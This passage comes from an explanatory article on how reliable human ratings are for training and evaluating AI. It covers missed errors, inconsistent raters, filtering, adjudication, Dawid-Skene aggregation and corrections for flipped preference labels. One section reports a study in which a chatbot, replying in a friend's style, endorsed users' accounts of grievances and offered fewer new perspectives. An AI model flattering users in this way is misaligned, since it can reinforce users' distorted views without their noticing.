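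The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The 300 checked examples covered five styles, so each of the authors' percentages is based on about 60 outputs at most, and the authors knew what they were testing. The crowd's rate also depends on how the researchers combined the marks. Four people normally rated each output, and the researchers used the most common answer. If every rater has a 40% chance of finding a particular error, at least one of the four will find it 87% of the time, but three or more will do so only 18% of the time. Some errors that the crowd "missed" may therefore have been found by one rater who was outvoted.

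When the tone was unaltered, the authors still found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowd workers did. The instructions told the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the workers were paid 60 pence for each pair of outputs and typically earned more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading both outputs and checking them for every type of error.

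Assertive outputs also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), but this doesn't show whether raters rewarded confidence or found good answers more convincing. The model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

### Judging current models

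All five models are long obsolete, and their error rates are a poor guide to today's systems, but the effect of tone has turned up again. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read one AI-written moral judgement about a picture and a short text, together with the reasoning behind it. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reasoning. When it contradicted itself, 69% of readers reported an error, compared with 66% when it included an invented detail and only 39% when it left out a crucial step. When the reasoning had no planted errors, 15.5% still reported one.

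Confident wording lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, compared with neutral wording. If 60% of readers would have reported an error in neutral prose, 48% would report one in confident prose. The estimate also covers reasoning without errors, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Omissions are also hard to catch, because a reader has to know what should have been there. A nurse who marks a dosage answer correct because every sentence in it is true may not realise that it should have mentioned kidney disease.

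People are now often worse than AI systems at checking facts, even with time to search. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers research the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes of five or six raters were right 80.6% of the time. An AI system with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. If the raters' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters must have shared many of their errors.

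Training matters more when the property is psychological. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. The researchers checked whether the replies soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the user's own account of what happened and who was to blame. In the earlier example, the chatbot would endorse the bereaved woman's account by agreeing that her sister was being selfish. Compared with the default replies, the friend's replies endorsed the user's account more and offered fewer new perspectives, while the therapist's did the reverse.

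Two clinically trained raters then coded some of the replies, and 94 members of the public coded them using a simplified version of the same questions. When both trained raters found soothing in a reply, a majority of the lay raters also found it 86% of the time, compared with 60% for endorsement. The lay raters scored the friend's and the therapist's replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A company that collected only helpfulness ratings would not detect how differently the two styles treat users' grievances.

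The 60% is uncertain because it comes from 18 of only 30 instances, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%. The trained raters also didn't agree well about endorsement, with agreement of 0.40 compared with 0.80 for soothing. But counting only the instances that both trained raters had confirmed should leave the clearer cases, which makes the lay raters' misses harder to excuse. Chi and colleagues didn't follow anyone up to see whether endorsement did harm. Any such harm belongs in the last row of the table, and neither the trained nor the lay raters could see it.

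Experts often disagree about current models in other fields too. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between experts who scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management, with kappas between 0.45 and 0.64 after several rounds of calibration. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored the same outputs, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.158. This figure probably exaggerates their disagreement, because nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale and so varied little.

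Experts sometimes prefer the same answers as non-experts. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated answers written by language models above answers written by other therapists, as general users did. The models' answers may have been better, or the therapists may have responded to the same clarity and warmth as general users. Ratings of a single written answer can't distinguish between these explanations.

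Raters can also be influenced by things outside the text. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people read an accurate, flattering or unflattering description of an AI model and then did three tasks with it. Those who read the flattering description started with a higher opinion of the model, and using it narrowed the gap but did not close it. How far people changed their minds depended on whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of their work did not predict the change. Participants were judging the model's usefulness and intelligence rather than marking particular errors, but their opinions resemble the overall ratings many developers collect.

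### Ratings with no opinion behind them

A rater who misses a wrong date is trying to report something real, but sometimes a rater has no opinion to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, many of their answers on some issues looked almost random. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Later researchers found that others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

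Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, that the same happens in RLHF. They distinguish four kinds of response. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In each example, the same person rated an identical reply more than once.

| Kind of response | What is behind it | Example | What to do with it |
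|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A stock reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made up from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that just repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
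| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, the paper proposes four tests of consistency. A rater can score the same item again later, score a reworded version, compare two answers in the opposite order, or score several items that involve the same value. It treats scores within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as consistent. Failing the first test suggests a non-attitude, and failing the second suggests a constructed preference. None of the tests detects a rater who consistently misunderstands the question. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while judging different properties.

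The authors found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated identical replies from the same model to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of PRISM is noise. To classify the cases, the authors also had to judge whether the content gave anyone a reason to prefer one score over another. Raters saw these replies within conversations, so a stock "you're welcome" might have followed good advice once and bad advice another time.

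The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by adjusting boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the first request also had a higher average score across all raters, 79.6 against 64.7. Some raters may have thought the second request was more innocent, and so been responding to a difference in meaning that Ghafouri and colleagues didn't see.

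Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer removed inconsistent raters. Since nobody had rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, they measured consistency within themes such as privacy or self-harm. For rater $a$ and theme $t$, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s scores in random groups of the same size}}.$$

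A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. This is a weaker test than repeating an item, because some prompts within a theme really are worse than others. Suppose one rater gives five privacy prompts 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, a variance of 450, and another gives them 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90, a variance of 6. If their random groups have average variances of 600 and 300, their ratios are 0.75 and 0.02. The first rater counts as far less consistent, but may just have read the prompts more carefully.

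According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by more than 13 points. The appendix supports smaller figures. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time. The majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7%, but removing the inconsistent half accounts for only the 17, or 11%. The shift in the average rating, 13.19 points, is the gap between the averages of the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

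Even the smaller figures matter to someone building a safety filter. The more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful, so removing them would lower the overall harm ratings, while removing the less consistent raters would raise them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

### Noise or a minority's views

Removing the people who see less harm corrects the ratings if those people are careless, but takes one side in a disagreement if they have a more permissive view. The evidence from PluriHarms doesn't show which is the case. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't single out a demographic group, but the people it removes could still share a view.

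Li and colleagues found some evidence that disagreement about harm is more than noise. People who used social media often or had experienced online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. These patterns were statistically reliable but small. Traits alone explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and combinations of traits explained 6.9%. Much of the variation comes from the prompts, and the rest could come from carelessness or differences in outlook that the questionnaire missed.

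Many companies filter raters by how well they agree with everyone else, which is risky. Suppose 100 raters mark 40 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Eighty of them share one view, 15 hold a stricter view and differ from the majority on 24 replies, and 5 click at random. The strict raters match the majority on 40% of the replies, while the random clickers match it on about 50%. If the company removes the 15 raters with the lowest agreement, it will mostly remove strict raters, who have a coherent view, and keep random clickers, who didn't read the replies. Agreement among the remaining raters will rise, and the data will look better. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practices, warns that standard measures of agreement reward companies for doing this.

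The same problem appears in real data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets with known spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, had rated the safety of language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, had answered questions about their work. The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed and left spammers in. They did the least damage when they removed fewer than 5% of raters. When they removed more, every filter moved the average label further from the genuine raters' average. On the survey of crowd workers, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

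The filters failed partly because they were designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. When "no" is the most common answer, someone who always clicks "no" will often agree with other raters.

*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging raters by whether they agree with themselves. In the example with 100 raters, this would keep the 15 strict raters and catch the 5 random clickers. But someone who always clicks "no" is perfectly consistent, so a company also needs items with an obvious answer, such as the swapped outputs in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. A rater who gives stable answers and passes those checks should stay in, however unusual their views. *NUTMEG* (2025) notes that methods that estimate each rater's accuracy (covered in the next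 section) can discard a minority's valid labels if they treat consensus as correct.

### Designing a rating task

The cheapest improvement is often to replace one overall score with several narrow questions. This helps most with properties that raters can see but give too little weight. Hosking and colleagues paid twice as much per pair of outputs for error questions as for overall scores. The questions also affect one another. Raters who had just looked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. A company that wants to know users' ordinary reactions should therefore get overall scores from a separate group.

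Chi and colleagues split each question again, asking first whether a behaviour was present and then how strong it was, from 1 to 4. This distinguishes raters who didn't notice the behaviour from those who noticed it but thought it minor. But asking a narrow question doesn't train raters to answer it. The lay raters who missed so much endorsement had been asked about it directly.

Repeating items is the simplest way to detect non-attitudes and random clicking. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their first answer. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per item. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, which raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

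The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but not to rank the others. If a rater gives the same answer to 80% of 20 repeated items, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 65% or 95%. With the 100 repeats per rater in the example, the margin falls to about 8 points. Repeats can't detect errors that raters share, because a nurse who trusts a confident answer on Monday will probably trust it again on Friday.

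The order of the answers is easy to vary. Suppose two answers are equally good but 60% of raters pick whichever is on the left. If answer A is always on the left, it appears to win by 60 to 40. If the software puts each answer on the left half the time, the raters' shared bias averages out and the result is close to 50 to 50. Hiding the model's name is just as easy, and Morabito and colleagues' results are a good reason to do it.

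Varying the wording takes more work, because someone has to write two versions that differ in phrasing but not in meaning. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not work, since the second asks about something extra. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that adding reworded items to the repeats costs 15–25% of the budget, and they recommend rewording 10–15% of items. They also estimate that 1,000 pairs would take two to four hours of skilled work. That allows less than 15 seconds per pair, which is hard to believe, especially as their own reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. Finding out whether raters interpret "helpful" differently takes interviews and comparisons between groups, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect that level of checking to add at least 50%.

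The best-supported way to improve raters' judgments of facts is to give them evidence. Jain and colleagues let their AI system decide the sentences it was most confident about and sent the other 280 to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority of unaided raters 71.3% of the time. Combining the AI's confident decisions with the raters' decisions gave the right answer on 89.3% of all the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the raters could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, the combined figure rose to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

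These gains may not last. As raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm. Giving every rater the same quotations can also lead them all to the same error if the source is wrong. Checking is also slow. Unaided raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, so a 20-sentence answer would take one person about 48 minutes. The company with 1,000 medical answers would struggle to check every sentence, but it could check those that state a dose.

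A rating task should also let people say that they cannot tell. Survey researchers have found that answers can shift dramatically when "don't know" is an option, which suggests that many of the original answers did not reflect real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" button and not penalising people for using it. Jain and colleagues, however, included a "Can't confidently assess" button but asked raters to try to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer. That makes sense for measuring how often people reach the right verdict, but it discourages raters from admitting when they cannot tell.

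The main drawback of letting raters choose "cannot tell" is that it reduces the number of usable ratings. If three nurses rate 1,000 answers and choose "cannot tell" 20% of the time, the company gets 2,400 usable ratings instead of 3,000, and would need to request 3,750 to get 3,000. The missing ratings will be concentrated on the hardest answers, so dropping those answers would make the chatbot look better than it is. If most nurses choose "cannot tell" for answers about drug interactions, asking more nurses wastes money, and the company should send those answers to a pharmacist.

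## Turning several unreliable ratings into one label

The company needs a single label for each of its 1,000 medical answers. When the three nurses split two to one, it can use the majority's label, have the nurses discuss the answer, or estimate how reliable each nurse is and weight their votes accordingly. Majority voting requires no extra work and works well when raters are about equally good and make mistakes independently. But it doesn't account for who cast each vote or what they noticed, either of which can matter more than the count.

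### Talking it over

In the second option, which doctors call *adjudication*, raters judge each case alone, then discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much difference this makes. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can destroy sight, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on.

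Discussion overturned the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 gradable images (6.2%), raising it in 97 of them. Agreement between the majority grades and the final ones was high by the usual measure (a weighted kappa of 0.91), but most of the patients were healthy and easy to grade. The majority had missed moderate or worse disease in 25 of the 210 images that showed it (11.9%), and had graded 58 of the 125 images with mild disease as healthy.

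The specialists rarely saw disease that wasn't there, but each of them missed 18% to 26% of the moderate or worse cases. Many early signs are tiny. If only one of three specialists notices a bulge in a blood vessel a few pixels wide, a vote discards the observation, whereas in a discussion that specialist can point it out to the others. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the images, and a specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. Missed bulges accounted for 36% of these cases. Another 20% involved disagreement over whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, which can appear in the same place in image after image.

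The discussions also changed the standard. The official definitions left gaps, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages counted as moderate or severe, and the specialists settled on sharper ones. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. So some of the overturned grades were probably reasonable readings of a vague rule rather than oversights. The comparison between the two groups is also a little unfair to the ophthalmologists, because only the specialists helped decide the correct grades.

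Adjudication can't correct an error that all three raters share, because they never discuss an image they graded identically. The 11.9% is therefore a minimum. The more recent intensive-care study described earlier has the same weakness. Discussion also can't make up for evidence that none of the raters have. Diagnosing swelling at the centre of the retina usually requires a stereoscopic image or a different kind of scan, so specialists who agree about it from a flat photograph may all be wrong.

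### What a few adjudicated labels can do

Adjudicating the grades for every image is rarely practical. Krause and colleagues trained an AI model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, and obtained adjudicated grades for only 3,737 others, equal to 0.22% of the training images. They used the adjudicated images to choose the model's settings, such as input image resolution, rather than to train it.

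The choice of image resolution shows why the quality of those few labels mattered. A small bulge may fill one pixel or less at the 299 × 299 pixels that an earlier model used, but it fills about seven at 779 × 779. Higher resolution hardly seemed to help models detect mild or worse disease when the researchers scored them against the specialists' majority grades, but it raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. The score is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The majority had overlooked many of the small signs, so a model that detected them scored little better against the majority grades.

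For moderate or worse disease, the AUC against adjudicated grades rose from 0.942 for the earlier model to 0.986 for the final one. This gain can't be attributed entirely to the small adjudicated set, because the researchers also added training images and changed the model's architecture. They didn't isolate the set's effect by repeating the search for model settings with majority grades. Still, a developer who can get only a few thousand careful labels should probably use them to choose between models and test them, rather than add them to a million rough labels, because label errors at those stages can lead to the wrong choice of model.

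### Estimating each rater's reliability

The company could weight the nurses' votes if it knew how often each nurse was right, but it can't count that without the right answers, which it doesn't have. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the right answers and each rater's accuracy together, for patient records in which the true answer was unavailable.

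Their model has two sets of unknowns. The first is the *prevalence* $\pi_k$, the share of items whose true class is $k$. The second is a table of error rates for each rater, known as a *confusion matrix*, in which $\theta_j(k,l)$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the label $l$ to an item whose true class is $k$. If the raters err independently once the truth is fixed, the probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$ and receives the labels $y_{i1}, y_{i2}, \dots$ is a simple product:

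$$P(z_i = k,\ y_i) = \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij}).$$

Here $z_i$ is the true class. Nobody observes it, so the probability of the labels alone is the sum of this product over all the classes. The best estimates of $\pi$ and $\theta$ make the full set of labels most probable. No formula gives them directly, but *expectation–maximisation* (EM) finds them by alternating between two easier calculations.

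1. In the expectation step, take the current error rates as correct and use Bayes's rule to compute the probability $T_{ik}$ that item $i$ belongs to class $k$:

$$T_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_{ij})}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_j(m, y_{ij})}.$$

2. In the maximisation step, take those probabilities as correct and recount the errors. An item with a 70% chance of belonging to class $k$ counts as seven-tenths of an item of that class:

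$$\theta_j(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik}.$$

The first round usually starts from the majority vote, and no later round can make the labels less probable. Crowdsourcing software such as Toloka's *DawidSkene* still uses these steps.

### An example with three nurses

With two equally common classes and one accuracy per rater, we can find the answer by hand. Suppose the nurses answer "Is this dose safe?" for a large number of doses, half of which are safe. Nurses A and B agree on 58% of them, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 52%. If A is right with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

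$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (2a-1)(2b-1)\right].$$

A nurse's *edge* is $2a-1$, which is 0 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who is always right. By the formula, the product of two nurses' edges is twice their agreement minus 1, which gives 0.16 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.64. A's edge is therefore 0.8 and the others' edges are 0.2, so the company can work out, without seeing any correct answers, that A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time.

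Suppose A says that a dose is safe and the other two say it isn't. If the dose is safe, this pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are 4 to 1 that the dose is safe, which is a probability of 0.8, even though most of the raters say it is unsafe.

| Who agrees with A | Share of doses | Probability that A's answer is right |
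|---|---|---|
| Both B and C | 34% | 95% |
| Only one of them | 48% | 90% |
| Neither | 18% | 80% |

The best rule here is to always follow A, which gives the right label 90% of the time. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the two weaker nurses make the labels worse when each vote counts equally. The company could also use the probabilities in the last column to choose which doses to send to a pharmacist, such as the 18% where A disagrees with both other nurses.

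EM gets to the same estimates very slowly. It starts from majority votes, and its first accuracy estimates are 82% for A and 76% for the other two, because B and C often outvote A. When A disagrees with both B and C, it takes six rounds before A's verdict counts as more likely right than wrong, and it takes hundreds before A's estimated accuracy approaches 90%. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". More raters, or raters who agree more often, speed it up.

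The example also needs a large number of doses, because raters who agree barely more often than chance provide very little evidence about one another. With only 1,000 doses, the margin of error on the 52% agreement between B and C is about three percentage points. If they happened to agree on 55%, the same calculation would put A's accuracy at 75% instead of 90%. At 51%, A's edge would be above 1, which is impossible.

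### Separate error rates for each class

Describing a rater who errs mostly in one direction takes a full confusion matrix rather than a single accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the example of a rater who picks the first of two classes 90% of the time, whichever is correct. Any label from that rater is equally probable under either class, so it cancels out of Bayes's rule. The same happens to labels from the people in the previous section who always click "no". A rater who overuses one label but whose choices still depend on the correct class keeps some influence.

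The matrices would also help with the eye photographs. The average specialist caught 77% of moderate or worse cases and raised a false alarm on about 0.8% of the other images. About 12% of the patients had moderate or worse disease. If one specialist reports it and two do not, the patient has about a 40% chance of having it, assuming independent errors. The majority is still more likely to be right, but the chance of disease is high enough to make these images worth discussing.

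Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on a harder task, deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They collected labels from up to 25 crowd workers for each occurrence of 45 words, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators. For most occurrences the model gave one sense a high probability, even for words that trained annotators had often disagreed about. But the model calculates that probability by assuming that errors are independent, so a high probability isn't evidence of independence.

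Larger matrices need more data. With five grades of eye disease, each rater's matrix has 20 separate numbers to estimate, compared with one in the nurses' example. Matrices are also a poor fit for scores on a continuous scale. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when AI judges score a quality that varies continuously, treating each score as a separate class makes Dawid and Skene's model wrong in a way that even unlimited data will not fix, and that the model may do worse than a plain average of the scores.

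### When the method goes wrong

Dawid and Skene's method usually needs at least three raters, like the comparison of diagnostic tests described earlier. It also assumes that most raters do better than chance. In the nurses' example, accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% produce exactly the same agreement as 90%, 60% and 60%, because the product of two negative edges is positive. This second solution reverses every label but fits the data equally well, so more ratings would not show which solution is correct.

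Which solution EM reaches depends on where it starts. Starting from the majority vote leads to the solution in which the nurses are mostly right. That solution is wrong if most raters are worse than chance, as happens with trick questions. If EM starts with everyone at 50%, it never moves. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) first computes rough error rates using linear algebra and then runs EM from there, which worked better in its tests than random starting points. A handful of trusted labels would also rule out the mirror solution.

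Copying is harder to notice. Suppose nurse C copies all of B's answers. B and C now agree on 100% of the doses, and A still agrees with each of them on 58%. The same calculation as before gives an accuracy of 58% for A and 100% for B and C. Their true accuracies are 90% for A and 60% for B and C. The company would use B's answers as its labels, consider them all correct, and perhaps dismiss A.

Partial copying does similar damage. If C copies only half the time, B and C agree on 76% of the doses, their estimated accuracy is 86%, and A's is 61%. The resulting labels are right about 70% of the time. Raters can also make the same errors without copying each other. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-recognise names, and if two nurses learned from the same outdated textbook, one would seem to have copied the other.

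AI judges resemble such copies. In Kohli's panel of nine language models, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. Across four datasets, neither this method nor weighting judges by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Some newer methods estimate how the judges' errors are related, and Kohli cites one, CARE, that cut aggregation errors by up to 25%. But reweighting votes can't help when all nine judges are wrong, as they were on 51 of the 1,000 items.

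The method also assumes that each item has one true class, so it treats a rater's minority view of good advice as inaccuracy.

### Flipped labels in preference data

The same idea applies to the comparisons that train reward models, though most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Here the usual error is a *flip*, in which a rater records the opposite of what they would have chosen with proper attention. Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that 20% of all labels are flipped at random. A then receives the 90% of votes that should go to it, less a fifth, plus a fifth of the 10% that should go to B:

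$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

As with the misclicks described earlier, the score gap shrinks, here from 2.20 to 1.05, but A stays ahead. Flips can still distort the ranking because they are more common in pairs that are harder to judge. If 80% of careful raters prefer C to D and no labels are flipped, the gap between C and D is 1.39, so C's smaller advantage looks larger than A's. Neural networks can also memorise individual flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in flips can cut the trained system's win rate by 30%.

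To correct for flips, we write down how they arise and fit the result to the data. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, $\sigma$ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and $\eta$ the flip rate. A label can arise because the rater had that preference and recorded it correctly, or because the rater had the opposite preference and it was flipped. Adding the two probabilities and taking the negative logarithm gives the corrected loss:

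$$L(\Delta) = -\ln\left[(1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\right].$$

Training makes the expression in square brackets match the observed rate of 0.74. With $\eta$ at 0.2, that happens when $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.9, so the gap between the scores returns to its correct value of 2.20. When $\eta$ is 0, the formula is the ordinary loss.

The correction also changes which labels influence training. Suppose a rater picks an answer that the model scores 5 points below the other. Under the ordinary loss, this label produces a gradient of 0.99 on the score difference, out of a maximum of 1. Under the corrected loss the gradient is only 0.02, because the label is much more likely to be a flip than a real preference. This protects the model from careless clicks, but it also means that when the model scores the worse answer far higher, a careful rater's correct label has little effect.

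### Where the flip rate comes from

The corrected loss needs a value for $\eta$, and the votes on a pair can't supply it. All the following combinations predict that 74% of votes will go to A:

| Assumed flip rate | Implied true preference for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 26% | 100% | Infinite |

More votes would not show which row is correct. At most, the data can set an upper limit on the flip rate. If 95% of raters agree on some pair, and flips are equally common everywhere, the flip rate can't be above 5%.

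The company could estimate the flip rate from trusted labels. If experts settle 500 clear-cut pairs and find that raters recorded the wrong choice on 100 of them, the flip rate is 20%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Giving raters the same item twice is cheaper. A rater with a fixed preference who slips independently 20% of the time will give the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. But repeated items can't reveal a misunderstanding that a rater applies consistently.

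Published estimates of the share of preference labels that are wrong vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a standard error-detection program on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one dataset, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Other researchers often quote a range of 20% to 40%. The program flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, so a figure near 50% could mean that half the labels are wrong, or that people's preferences in that dataset are too varied or subtle for the model to predict.

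### Four recent methods

Three recent methods use essentially the same corrected loss and differ mainly in how they get the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, treat the rate as a setting and try several values. They have one version for reward models and another for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that guessing too high a rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that every careful rater would choose the same answer. If only 90% would, raising the guess from 20% to 25% widens the gap from 2.20 to 3.89, as the table above shows.

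*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a reliability for each rater, as Dawid and Skene did. There may be no second or third rater to compare against, so it uses the predictions of the model being trained instead. Suppose the rater's current reliability is 80%, and the model gives A a 90% chance of being the better answer. If the rater chose A, the label is correct with probability 0.72/0.74, or 97%. If the rater chose B, the probability is 0.08/0.26, or 31%, so training mostly treats the label as a vote for A. The rater's new reliability is the average of these probabilities over all their labels, and the cycle repeats. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true reliability if the model's predictions already match people's true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to the wrong labels.

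Xu and colleagues predict a separate flip rate for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model scores them. The method assumes that flips depend on these features in a simple way. If people sincerely prefer shorter answers, a method that predicts flips on long ones may treat that preference as an error.

SelectiveRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, drops suspicious labels instead of correcting them. It works with scores for single answers. It compares each label with the scores that the reward model predicts for texts of similar meaning, and pairs labels with predictions to keep the total mismatch small. It pairs only a set share of the data, and training ignores the remaining labels. The best share to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, so this method also needs an estimate of the noise.

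The following table compares ordinary training with three of the methods. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's. The tests differ too much to compare the methods with each other.

| Method and test | Flips added | Ordinary training | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, real ratings from 227 people | None | 36.7 | 41.1 |
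| Unbiased reward model, summaries | None | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Unbiased reward model, summaries | 40% | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| Flipping-aware DPO, UltraFeedback | None | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Flipping-aware DPO, UltraFeedback | 40% | 64.4 | 69.8 |

The gains are larger when researchers flip labels themselves, but those tests favour the methods. Xu and colleagues flipped labels using the same type of formula that their method fits. With 40% of labels flipped, their method distinguished good answers from bad 98.8% of the time on one dataset, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO. Real raters' errors are unlikely to follow the formula so closely. With no added flips, the same method raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate unchanged.

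RE-PO's best result was a rise from 28.5% to 35.5% with a small Mistral model, but this depended on setting the raters' initial reliability to 90%. Initial values of 55%, 75% or 99% gave only about 31%. Wang and colleagues' version of DPO averaged 85.9% on one small model, far above ordinary DPO's 71.4% but barely above an older robust method's 85.3%.

SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error of predicted scores from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset with added flips, while the best competing method reached 0.066. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model, its score on a safety test rose from 0.727 to 0.745. All these language models are small and old by current standards. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) gives guarantees that don't depend on a particular model and describe how performance on new data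 worsens as the noise rate rises. Studies of weaker AI systems labeling data for stronger ones also commonly start from the same random-flip noise model.

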